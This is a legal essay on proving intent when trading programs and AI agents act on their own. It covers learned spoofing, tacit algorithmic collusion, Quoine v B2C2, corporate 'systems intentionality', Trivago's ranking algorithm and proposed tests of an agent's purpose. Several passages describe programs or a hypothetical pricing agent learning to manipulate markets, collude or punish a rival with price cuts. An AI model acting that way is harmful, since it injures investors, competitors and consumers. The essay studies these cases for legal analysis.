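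Prosecuting the owner of a program that learned to spoof would be difficult because the spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel, and the owner may have intended only to make money. An expert could test the program on many order books and record whether it withdraws large orders whenever they are about to trade. The results would be good evidence of how the program behaves, but not of what the owner intended. If the owner read them and kept the program running, prosecutors could argue that the owner placed every later order intending to cancel it. *Coscia* does not settle that point because Coscia had chosen his program's rules himself.

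### Programs that hold back together

Trading programs that learn can also make money by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every share they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 33 shares, the price rises to about $106.67, and each earns about $111. If each stops at 25 shares, the price reaches only $105 and each earns $125. Either trader could earn still more by buying extra shares while the other held back, so the arrangement is hard to sustain without a promise.

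Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that programs could sustain collusion anyway. They used Q-learning, the same simple method that Calvano and colleagues used in their experiments with consumer prices. Two programs were given the value of an asset and traded it against a market maker, investors who ignored news about its value, and others who traded at random. The programs could not communicate with each other. On Calvano and colleagues' profit index, where 1 is a perfect cartel, they averaged about 0.75 when there was little random trading. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel gains little in such a market (12.5% in the example above).

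To find out how the programs did it, the researchers introduced an unexpected order that moved the price against them. After a tiny disturbance, the programs carried on as before. After a larger one, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which reduced their profits, and then returned to restrained trading. They had learned to treat a large price move as a sign that someone had stopped trading with restraint. When the researchers removed past prices from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

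When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still earned extra profit, but without punishing each other. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program gave it a low score and rarely tried it again. But if the trade made money through good luck, the program gave it a high score and repeated it until the score became more accurate. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". Such trading would pass any legal test based on threats, as Ana's and Ben's pricing did.

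In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), Aaron Brown objected that there can be no collusion without an agreement and no wrongdoing without intent. He is right about section 1 of the Sherman Act, and the researchers say their programs had neither an agreement nor intent. But the trading still harms other investors, because prices in the simulation reflected the asset's value less accurately and the market became less liquid.

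It is uncertain how far the result applies to real markets, partly because the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle and used identical learning settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues suggested that traders who rely on similar AI models effectively form a kind of hub-and-spoke conspiracy. That stretches the legal term, because sharing a supplier does not amount to an agreement among the traders. Results also differ for market makers, who quote prices to everyone else. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which learning market makers tended to compete harder when they were more exposed to better-informed traders.

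### When recklessness is enough

Some American rules require less than purpose. The SEC brought its case against Athena under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraud and manipulation in securities trading. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough under these rules but did not decide whether recklessness is. Federal appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, usually defined as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, has a similar rule that expressly covers reckless conduct. The provision that bans spoofing also bans trading that shows "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading at the close, but in 2013 the commission said that recklessness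 is not enough for spoofing.

A firm whose own tests showed its program placing decoys would probably be reckless if it used the program without fixing it. It is less clear whether a firm that never ran such tests would be reckless. Studies such as Mizuta's and official warnings make the general risk harder to deny. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. But a general warning doesn't make manipulation by a particular program an obvious danger. An exchange's alert about that program's orders would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the firm ignored it.

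Even then, recklessness may not be enough. In *Hochfelder* the Supreme Court described manipulation as intentional conduct meant to deceive investors by controlling or artificially affecting prices. If a court takes that description literally, a regulator can't prove recklessness instead of purpose, because conduct without that purpose isn't manipulation. This problem doesn't arise with a false social media post, because a court can find that the post was false before considering what its author knew.

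Deception is also less straightforward when the target is a program. Coscia's decoys mostly fooled other firms' algorithms, and the Seventh Circuit held that this was fraud. In a different case, a jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg of taking $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by automated contracts, after he drove up the price of the assets he was borrowing against. In May 2025 a New York judge, Arun Subramanian, ruled that the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Subramanian acquitted him of one charge and vacated the convictions on the other two, which prosecutors had brought in the wrong district. The ruling does not contradict *Coscia*, because Coscia's decoys gave a false impression of demand, but it shows that exploiting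 a program's rules is not always deception.

No American case against the owner of a program that learned manipulation by itself had been reported by early December 2026.

### The EU's effect-based rule

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, a regulator can establish manipulation from the effects or likely effects of trading, without proving that anyone intended them. Article 12 covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and orders that are likely to fix a price at an abnormal or artificial level. It expressly mentions algorithmic trading, including orders that make it harder to identify genuine ones or that start or strengthen a trend.

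The owner of Mizuta's program could therefore be liable in Europe even if he had never imagined that it would start a price rise and sell into it. Dou and colleagues' programs are a harder case because they placed genuine orders and only traded less than competing traders would have, so it is difficult to say which order gave a false signal.

State of mind still matters in other parts of EU law. Under Article 12, a person who spreads false or misleading information is liable only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading, so the owner of Byrd's posting program could be liable through negligence. A separate directive requires member states to criminalize serious manipulation when it is intentional. Regulators can also consider intent when they set a fine. For example, in 2013 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Coscia about $900,000 for using his software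 on a London exchange. The UK's earlier market abuse rules also covered orders likely to give a misleading impression, and they did not require deliberate conduct, but the regulator stressed that he had acted deliberately.

The main objection to a rule based on effects is that honest trading can have the same effects as manipulation. A pension fund that sells two million shares in an afternoon may cause the price to fall. A dealer who withdraws her quotes during a panic may give other traders a mistaken idea of how many shares are for sale. If she risks a fine whenever this happens, she may quote less often or charge more, which would make trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

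Article 12 has a defence for someone who traded for legitimate reasons and in line with an accepted market practice. The defence is narrow because the trader must meet both conditions and a national regulator must have formally accepted the practice. Regulators have accepted few practices, so most honest traders have to argue instead that their orders were not false or misleading.

That argument still leaves a narrower question about intent. Coscia's large orders were misleading because he did not want anyone to accept them, whereas the pension fund really does want to sell. An investigator can look for the same difference in a learning program's behaviour by checking whether it lets its large orders trade or withdraws them when a trade becomes likely. This is much easier than proving what the owner intended, and it would clear the dealer who cancels 98% of her orders but accepts whatever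 trades come. It also puts the risk of unexpected behaviour on the owner, who can be fined for a strategy that nobody at the firm chose.

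## Whose state of mind counts when programs act alone: Quoine v B2C2 and Australian company law

Michael Coscia chose his program's rules, so nobody doubted that his state of mind was the one that counted. In April 2017, trading programs on a Singapore exchange moved more than 3,000 bitcoins around midnight, and no person on either side knew until afterwards. In Quoine v B2C2, the courts had to decide whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake.

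### Thirteen trades around midnight

The facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, continually offering to buy and sell. Its Quoter Program set those offers using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English trading firm, also made markets on the exchange, with software that its director Maxime Boonen had designed almost alone. Five things then happened:

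1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. The alert for such faults was off.
2. Customers gradually used up the existing orders, and by 19 April few were left.
3. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed the currency ether from Quoine. The exchange's software checked whether they could repay by working out what it would cost to buy ether at the prices on the order book. With so few orders left, it concluded that they could not, and it automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
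4. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it used a fallback, known as a deep price, of 10 bitcoins for one ether.
5. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. But B2C2's offers were now the cheapest ones left, so the exchange matched them with the forced purchases.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", so B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

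### Why knowledge of the mistake mattered

Quoine's main defence was that its two customers had bought by mistake. A mistake is not usually enough to escape a contract, because the other party must be able to rely on what they appeared to agree. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it, which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside under the more flexible rules called equity, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

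For example, a seller might write a price per pound when he means a price per piece. A buyer who knows the market, notices the mistake and quickly accepts can't hold him to it. But B2C2 did not know that it was trading, let alone that its customers were confused. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, argued that if only knowledge at the moment of the trade counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the rule. But they also thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as able to foresee other people's mistakes.

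### The programmer's-knowledge rule

The trial judge had compared trading software to a kitchen blender. The person who puts in the ingredients and switches the blender on knows what it is about to do. But a programmer decides how trading software will behave before it runs, so the judge looked at what the programmer knew when writing it. Four of the five appeal judges agreed, at least for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input.

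They also extended the period, so that the knowledge of the programmer, or of the person running the program, counts from the time of programming until the contract is made. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that Quoine's orders were disappearing, and had left his software running to profit, his knowledge would have counted against B2C2. Anything he learned after the trades would not have counted.

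The majority asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He did not have to foresee the particular mistake, so Quoine did not need to show that he had thought about passwords.

Quoine still lost. Boonen testified that his program would have stopped without a price to work from. He had lowered the deep price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. He had changed his code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's slip, but the trial judge accepted that this was a coincidence. The judge found that Boonen thought trades at the deep price were unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen, and described the design as opportunistic but not sinister.

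Boonen's explanation is incomplete because a program that needs a number to keep calculating does not have to offer to trade at that number. The trial judge accepted that the deep price was also meant to protect B2C2 if an extreme trade happened, and that the strategy might not have been wholly defensive. But wanting an extreme trade to favour B2C2 is different from knowing that the other party will be trading by mistake.

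The majority also rejected the defence for another reason. The exchange had placed orders to buy at the best available price, and the customers got that price. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The judges thought this might be enough to defeat the main version of Quoine's defence, so a later court could treat their rule about programmers as not essential to the result.

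### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed there had been no mistake about a term, but thought equity could also deal with other fundamental mistakes.

His main objection was that the majority left out what the buyer knew about the market at the time of the trade, which is what a court normally looks at to decide whether the buyer recognised a mistake. The majority instead asked what Boonen had believed months earlier, in the abstract, about every trade that might happen at his deep price. Under that test, B2C2 could keep the money from an obviously mistaken trade unless Boonen had thought that all such trades would be mistakes.

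Mance proposed that a court should be able to set a trade aside if any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He did not think this test was speculative, because Boonen had in fact seen that something was wrong. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority had ruled that the email came too late to count, and added that a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would be unlikely to report one. Mance thought it was unconscionable to keep the money once the mistake was obvious, even if Boonen had not planned anything.

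He also answered the argument that traders who use algorithms accept the consequences. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he did not believe that anyone had agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction. Quoine had been careless, but people who make mistakes often are, and the same breakdown could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Courts already judge people by what a reasonable person would have understood when they interpret contracts and when they decide whether someone was dishonest.

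The majority replied that B2C2 and the customers had chosen a way of trading in which nobody would review the terms, and had not bargained for a right to review them afterwards. This argument is stronger against the exchange, which wrote the rules, than against Pulsar, whose account held only about 13.5 bitcoins when the software sold about 3,000 on its behalf.

Mance's test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate. It would be much harder to apply at 1.5 times, when some reasonable traders would suspect a fault and others a sudden shortage. Mance also accepted that a court applying equity might refuse to undo a trade once an innocent third party had bought the proceeds. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 did not rely on those sales, but under Mance's approach a trader in a later case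 might keep more of its windfall if its software resold the proceeds faster.

### Three programmers

Suppose Alice, Bruno and Chloe each run a program that sells ether at 250 times the market rate during a breakdown.

Alice set a high fallback price so that her program would not stop. Under the majority's rule, her trades stand unless she learned of the breakdown in time and left the program running to profit from it. Under Mance's test, a court can undo them even though she had good reasons for choosing the price, because any trader would have seen the error.

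Bruno chose the same price because he hoped a rival's system would fail and buy from him at any price. Mance's test gives the same answer as for Alice. The majority's answer depends on which of their sentences a court applies. In one, they ask whether the programmer knew that *only* a mistaken party would accept. In another, they say it is enough that he expected a mistake *might* happen and designed the program to exploit it. If Bruno thought a real market panic could also fill his order, only the second version would count against him. The second makes more sense, since otherwise he could protect himself by imagining one buyer who was not mistaken. Even under the second version, he might keep the money if a court decided, as in *Quoine*, that the rival had been mistaken about how the system would work and not about a term of the contract.

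Chloe trained a program to maximise profit, and it learned to quote extreme prices whenever the order book was nearly empty. She could not have foreseen the trade. The majority limited their rule to deterministic programs, which they described as always giving the same output for the same input and being unable to develop their own responses. A trained program can fit the first description but not the second, because once training ends it may always respond to a nearly empty order book in the same way, even though no person chose that response.

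If a court asked what Chloe knew when she trained the program, it would almost always find that she knew nothing relevant, and her trades would stand. The later part of the majority's period, after training, is more useful. If her records show that the program made such a sale in March, and that she kept it running in the hope of another, a court can find knowledge even though she did not foresee the first one. Mance's test applies to Chloe unchanged because it does not depend on foresight. The trial judge expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but he did not say how.

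To apply the majority's rule, a court must also be able to identify the programmer. Boonen designed B2C2's program and was a director of the company. If forty engineers at a bank had each written part of the program, and a risk manager had chosen the price, perhaps none of them would have known enough to satisfy the rule.

### Reading a company's purpose from its systems

Courts had to decide whose state of mind counts as a company's long before trading software existed. Under the traditional English rule, only the state of mind of the directors and a few other senior people counts. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, argue that this works for small family firms but not for large companies, where many employees each know a little. The rule also rewards a board for not finding out what the company is doing.

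In *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022), Elise Bant proposes looking at the company's systems instead, which she calls "systems intentionality". A system can be anything from a sales procedure to an automated payment program. Bant thinks a company's intentions exist in its systems, so a court that correctly describes the system has found the intention and doesn't need to attribute any person's intention to the company.

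She compares a company to a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to make a cake, and using a programmable food processor doesn't change that. If the first few attempts produce pancakes, that may have been a mistake. But a cook who keeps following the same steps and starts selling the pancakes means to make pancakes, whatever the cook calls the recipe. A company's intention likewise depends on the system it actually uses, which may differ from the one in its policy documents.

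Bant then explains how the usual grades of fault apply to a company that runs a system. The company intends the conduct the system involves. It intends a result if the system is suited to producing that result and always or usually does so. It knows whatever it must know for the system to work. It is reckless if it unreasonably carries on despite obvious risks, or despite repeated harm it has done nothing to address. It can generally claim a "systems error" only if the system failed, for example because someone left out a step.

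On this approach, B2C2 intended to offer ether at 10 bitcoins when the order book was empty, because its program did that. But the program had regularly made these offers and other traders had normally ignored them, so it did not usually produce windfalls. If B2C2 had kept the deep price after three windfalls, it would have struggled to argue that a fourth was accidental.

### The college that removed its safeguards

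Several judges of the High Court of Australia accepted this way of reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), although the case was about a college and not an algorithm. Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses for up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees, and the student then owed it the money plus a 20% loan fee. A student who withdrew before a deadline, about two weeks into each unit, owed nothing for that unit. The college recruited students through agents, who earned commission if a student stayed past the deadline.

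The college knew that agents might mislead people or sign up students who could not do the course, and it had two safeguards. About 48 hours after someone applied, staff phoned to check that the applicant understood the debt and could study online. Staff also withdrew students who never took part and could not be reached. In 2015 enrolments fell, and the agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult". That September the college removed both safeguards, and it kept claiming fees for the students who enrolled without them.

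The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, accused the college of unconscionable conduct. The college argued that it had not intended the risks to materialise. The High Court rejected this argument, though it might have helped the college under *Feeney*, since the college wanted the fees. All seven judges ruled for the ACCC, in six separate judgments, according to Hearsay's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*.

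Justice Michelle Gordon went furthest, endorsing Bant's model and writing that "a corporate system can be understood as a manifestation of corporate intentionality", as the law firm Macpherson Kelley reports. Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported the relevant part of her reasoning, and Justice Edelman developed a related approach. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot answered the college's argument more narrowly, saying that it relied on an incomplete description of the facts.

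Those facts made the case fairly easy for Bant's approach. The college had used the safeguards, knew what they prevented and removed them when they hindered sales. A college that had never thought of phoning its applicants would have had the same gap in its system, but it would not have made a decision that needed explaining.

The court also held Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, liable for his part. He had to know the facts that made the conduct unconscionable, but not that it was unconscionable. Bant's approach therefore does not remove the need to establish what an individual defendant knew.

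Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* argues that the ruling extends to wrongdoing through AI. This is reasonable, since a program can carry out a company's procedure as easily as its staff can. But the judges applied a ban on unconscionable conduct that expressly covers a "system of conduct". They did not decide whether a system would be enough to prove an offence that requires a specific intent, such as spoofing. The University of Western Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Holista Colltech Ltd* (2024) records that the Federal Court had also cited Bant's work five months earlier, in a case about a company's duty to keep investors informed, but a citation alone does not show that the court adopted her approach.

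### Trivago's green price

Sometimes a court does not need to find anyone's state of mind. Trivago, a hotel price comparison website, told Australian television viewers that they could easily find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, it showed one offer in large green type. The algorithm that chose this offer gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago when a user clicked. If one site offered a room for $200 and another for $180, the $200 offer could appear in green because that site paid more.

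In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), experts testified that Trivago had highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in about 66% of listings. The court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and an appeal failed. Trivago later had to pay A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

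Australian law prohibits misleading conduct whether or not anyone meant to mislead. The court could therefore compare what the company told consumers through its adverts and green type with what the algorithm did, without deciding whether the engineers' or the executives' state of mind counted. The result would have been the same if the algorithm had learned by itself to favour the better-paying sites. But this approach works only where a company has told people something that a court can check, and B2C2 had told nobody that its price was fair.

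### When a bad design works perfectly

Bant's approach may treat design errors as intentions. In *Quoine*, for example, the exchange never checked whether a borrower had enough bitcoins before selling them, which Mance called a "design oversight". The exchange worked as designed when it sold 3,000 for Pulsar, so on Bant's account Quoine intended that sale. But the Quoter Program's failure would count as an error, because the new passwords stopped the program from doing its job. It seems odd to call one oversight an intention and the other an error when nobody at Quoine wanted either result.

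The approach is more convincing when a system keeps producing the same result. Bant has applied it to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used software to claim money back from people on benefits. The software often spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The figure was wrong, but the software was working as designed, and officials who kept using it after many complaints could hardly call each new demand a mistake.

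Repetition is limited evidence of intent, however, because a company may never look at what its program produces. If a hotel's pricing program learned to match every discount and nobody checked, Bant's test suggests that the hotel intended the matching, even though its owner might not have known about it.

The other main objection is that the approach blurs intention with negligence. The law firm Sparke Helmore, in *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, reads the 2024 ruling as meaning that if a company's system created a foreseeable risk and the risk materialised, it is irrelevant whether the company intended that. Foreseeability is normally the test for negligence, and the short-lived rule in *DPP v Smith* similarly treated obvious results as intended.

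Bant and Faugno argue that a court can examine a company's systems to tell whether the company overlooked a precaution or rejected it as bad for business. By contrast, they think some newer offences, which punish a company for failing to prevent wrongdoing, tend to treat every failure as carelessness. Their argument is persuasive when there is a record of the decision, as there was at Captain Cook College, but much less so when the court knows only that a precaution was missing.

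The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, considered the model in 2022 and did not recommend adopting it immediately. It suggested that Parliament might first try it in particular offences. An offence that requires only recklessness would be a safer place to start than one that requires purpose, because a court could punish a company for keeping a harmful program without finding that the company wanted the harm.

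## Proposed legal tests for the purpose of AI agents

In *Quoine*, the judges assessed B2C2's knowledge by what the designer of its program knew. That approach is less helpful for a language-model agent, because its owner may type a one-line goal and let the agent choose how to achieve it. Several lawyers and computer scientists have therefore proposed tests for the purpose of the agent itself, or ways of using its behaviour as evidence about people. Others think courts should stop looking for purpose in such cases.

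Suppose Nora sells kettles online and has one serious rival. She tells a language-model agent, which she rents from a developer, to maximise her long-run profit. Both sellers charge $50. When the rival drops to $45, the agent waits a week, cuts Nora's price to $40 until the rival gives up, and then goes back to $50. Nobody told it to retaliate. (Language models also kept prices high in the pricing experiments described earlier.)

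Nora has no agreement with her rival, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply, whatever her purpose. Purpose could matter under section 5 of the FTC Act, at least as Judge Chun read it in the Amazon case, so in this example Nora faces a section 5 claim.

### Ashton's definitions

Ashton turned the criminal law's grades of intent into conditions that a court could apply to a program. An agent directly intends a result of its action if it meets all four of these:

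1. The agent could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. It aims at or desires the result, or it had other options that, by its own estimate, were less likely to cause the result.

The agent also directly intends any intermediate step that is necessary for a result it intends.

An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends some other result through the same action and estimates that the side effect is almost certain to follow, either from the action alone or from the action together with the intended result. The second alternative covers plans that may fail. For example, a man who bombs a plane for the insurance money may think his bomb has only a 30% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are not almost certain when he plants it, but they are if his plan works, so he obliquely intends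 them.

Suppose Nora's agent estimates an 80% chance that the rival will go back to $50 if the agent retaliates, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The agent then directly intends the rival's return to $50, even if nothing inside the agent resembles a desire. If the rival does return to $50, the rival's customers are certain to pay $5 more, so the agent obliquely intends that too.

The weak point is the second half of the fourth condition. The rival's customers would also have been less likely to pay more if the agent had held its price, so their loss counts as *directly* intended too. The same is true of the deaths of the passengers on the plane, which leaves few cases for oblique intent to cover. Ashton defends the condition as a description of what courts do when they can't observe a defendant's mental state. If someone knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, courts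 don't require proof of a desire to harm. That defence is reasonable for the gun case, but a court that had to distinguish "because of" from "in spite of", as in *Feeney*, could not use this condition to do it.

Ashton also defines ulterior intent, which concerns future acts. An agent has it if it is committed to acting in a certain way when a foreseeable situation arises, and would intend the result of that act. A program with a fixed rule to retaliate against a rival's price cut would therefore have the intent before the rival cut its price. Ashton notes the awkward consequence that, under the English law of attempts, merely switching on a program with a conditional plan to commit a crime might already count as committing one. Nora's agent is a less clear case because a language model can respond differently to the same situation on different days.

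All these definitions depend on the agent's own estimates, and Nora's agent may never have recorded its estimate of 80%. An expert could ask it for a figure later, but would get a new estimate, not a record of the old one. Ashton worked through invented cases, mostly about bombs, and did not try the definitions on a real system.

### What if the outcome were certain anyway?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start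 the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The definition covers only direct intent, so it makes no difference that Bob knew the fire would destroy the car.

In the formal version, the agent follows a policy *π*, a rule for what to do in each situation. It intentionally caused an outcome if there is an alternative policy *π̂*, and a set of outcomes *Y* that includes the one in question, such that:

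$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\right]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expected from the policy it followed. The right side is the utility it would have expected from the alternative if, in the circumstances *W*, the outcomes in *Y* had still turned out as they did under *π*. The outcome must have occurred in one of those circumstances. *Y* and *W* must also be minimal, so that removing any part of either makes the condition fail. This excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

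Here is the calculation for Nora's agent over ten weeks, with invented profits. The rival cuts its price in week 1.

| What happens | Week 1 | Week 2 | Weeks 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retaliates in week 2 and the rival returns to $50 | $400 | $200 | $8,000 | $8,600 |
| The agent holds at $50 and the rival stays at $45 | $400 | $400 | $3,200 | $4,000 |
| The agent holds at $50 but the rival returns anyway | $400 | $400 | $8,000 | $8,800 |

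Holding is much worse for the agent than retaliating, unless the rival is certain to return, in which case holding is slightly better. The agent therefore intended the rival's return. It did not intend the rival's customers to be $5 poorer, because it would have had the same reason to retaliate if each of them had been about to lose $5 anyway. Ward and colleagues' definition and Ashton's give opposite answers on whether the agent intended the customers' loss.

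However, the definition would also count an ordinary price match as an intentional attempt to raise a rival's price, provided that the agent expected it to work. Suppose an agent only *matches* the rival at $45, which wins back customers and earns $700 in week 2, and the rival then gives up and returns to $50. The agent earns $9,100 in total. Even if the rival were certain to return anyway, holding would earn only $8,800, so the agent would still have a reason to match. But Ward and colleagues allow for people who act for several reasons at once, like a donor who wants to help, to look generous and to get a tax deduction. If the agent could have had both the rival's return and the extra customers without matching, it would have had no reason to match, so under the definition it intended both. A court would need a further requirement, perhaps that the cut made no sense except for its effect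 on the rival. The cut to $40 meets that requirement because it earned $200 less in week 2 than holding would have.

An agent's beliefs and utilities are hard to observe, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. A tester fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same results as the formal definition if the agent always chooses the best available policy, whatever the tester changes, and switches policy only when it gains from doing so.

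Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version of the test to real systems. In the video game CoinRun, researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed right in front of it, the program kept running to the right, so it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places did stop for the coin. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple".

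One result suggests that the test can misidentify intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence indicated what the text was about, or led the model to give more weight to harm.

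An expert witness in Nora's case would face the same problem. The expert could tell a copy of her agent that the rival's $45 price is a sale that will end on Monday whatever anyone does. If the copy no longer cuts to $40, that suggests the original cut was meant to get the rival to raise its price again. But mentioning the rival's plans might also have led the model to take competition law into account. The expert would have to try many wordings, and even consistent results would be evidence of the agent's purpose, not Nora's.

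### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the agent as evidence about the people behind it. They don't think it has a mind or should be a legal person. After harm occurs, a court would look at:

- the agent's goal, as shown by its objective function, reward or training examples, as evidence of intent
- its ability to predict results, as evidence of what people should have foreseen
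- its safeguards, as evidence of whether people took reasonable care.

They would then map the links between developers, users and programs and use the same evidence to divide responsibility among the people.

The proposal's only formula is an old test for negligence, so it has no formal condition for intent. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost Nora's developer $20,000 to stop the agent from answering a price cut with a deeper one. If retaliation has a 10% chance of costing customers $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so the developer should have paid for the precaution.

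Mukherjee and Chang would treat a reward built to get around copyright protection as evidence of specific intent. A goal such as maximising user engagement "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence. By that reasoning, "maximise long-run profit" is hardly evidence of any of these. The case against the developer would then depend on what it foresaw and what safeguards it used, and so would rest on a lesser degree of fault than purpose.

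Mukherjee and Chang's account of foresight favors claimants. If a test log shows the agent predicting that a price cut will bring the rival back, they would treat the developer as having known this. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, but under the Model Penal Code a developer who never read the log was at most negligent. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer can't plead ignorance of a risk described in the training data. They say the proposal is not strict liability, because nobody is at fault for a harm that neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions would have revealed. But a large language model's training data describes price wars and most other business risks, so if the training data counts, this exception may cover few harms.

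Mukherjee and Chang apply the proposal to five real disputes, including those over RealPage and Workday, but they take the facts largely from complaints and early rulings. For example, they find an anticompetitive goal in RealPage's software by quoting the Justice Department's allegation that it "replaces competition with coordination", rather than the software's objective function. Such allegations can be wrong, as in *Mach*, where Yardi's source code contradicted what the renters had alleged about it. In the Workday case, they rely on regulators' warnings to show that discrimination was foreseeable. That may help to show carelessness, but not the purpose that Judge Lin required for the intent claim.

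Nora's own responsibility would depend on what she knew, or could have found out, about the agent. If the developer's manual contained a warning about retaliation and she used the agent because she wanted retaliation, her legal position would be much worse than if the manual didn't mention it.

### Scoring an agent's behaviour

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far an agent behaves like someone who acts intentionally. In their Functional Intentionality Test, raters give it 0 to 4 points each for purpose (*P*, keeping a stable goal), foresight (*F*), volition (*V*, starting tasks unprompted), temporal commitment (*T*, sticking to a plan over time) and coherence (*C*, taking steps that fit the goal and the agent's explanations). The score is the average:

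$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

A score below 1 is level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 begin at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6.

Nora's agent might score 3 on everything except volition. A rater who thinks it starts only simple plans by itself would give it 2 for volition, so its average would be 2.8 and it would be at level 2. A rater who considers a price war a multi-step plan would give it 3, and the agent would reach level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari say their thresholds are provisional and that nobody has yet shown that raters agree. They have not tried the test on a real system.

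A bigger limitation for a court is that the score does not identify which outcome the agent intended. An agent that searched for cheap vaccines just as persistently would get the same score as Nora's. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the levels to guide supervision, and the test is better suited to that use. For example, a high-scoring agent might need a person's approval for important actions.

The suggested design changes could still produce evidence. One is to limit an agent's memory, which reduces its commitment to a plan. Without any record of past prices, Nora's agent could not retaliate. If the developer's tests showed this but it still sold the agent with a long memory, a court could ask why. There may be an ordinary reason, such as that the agent also needed the memory to forecast demand for kettles.

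In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts should sometimes treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while holding people responsible for it. They point out that the law already attributes intent to companies, which have no minds, and judges the intent of parties to a contract more by their outward behaviour than by their private thoughts.

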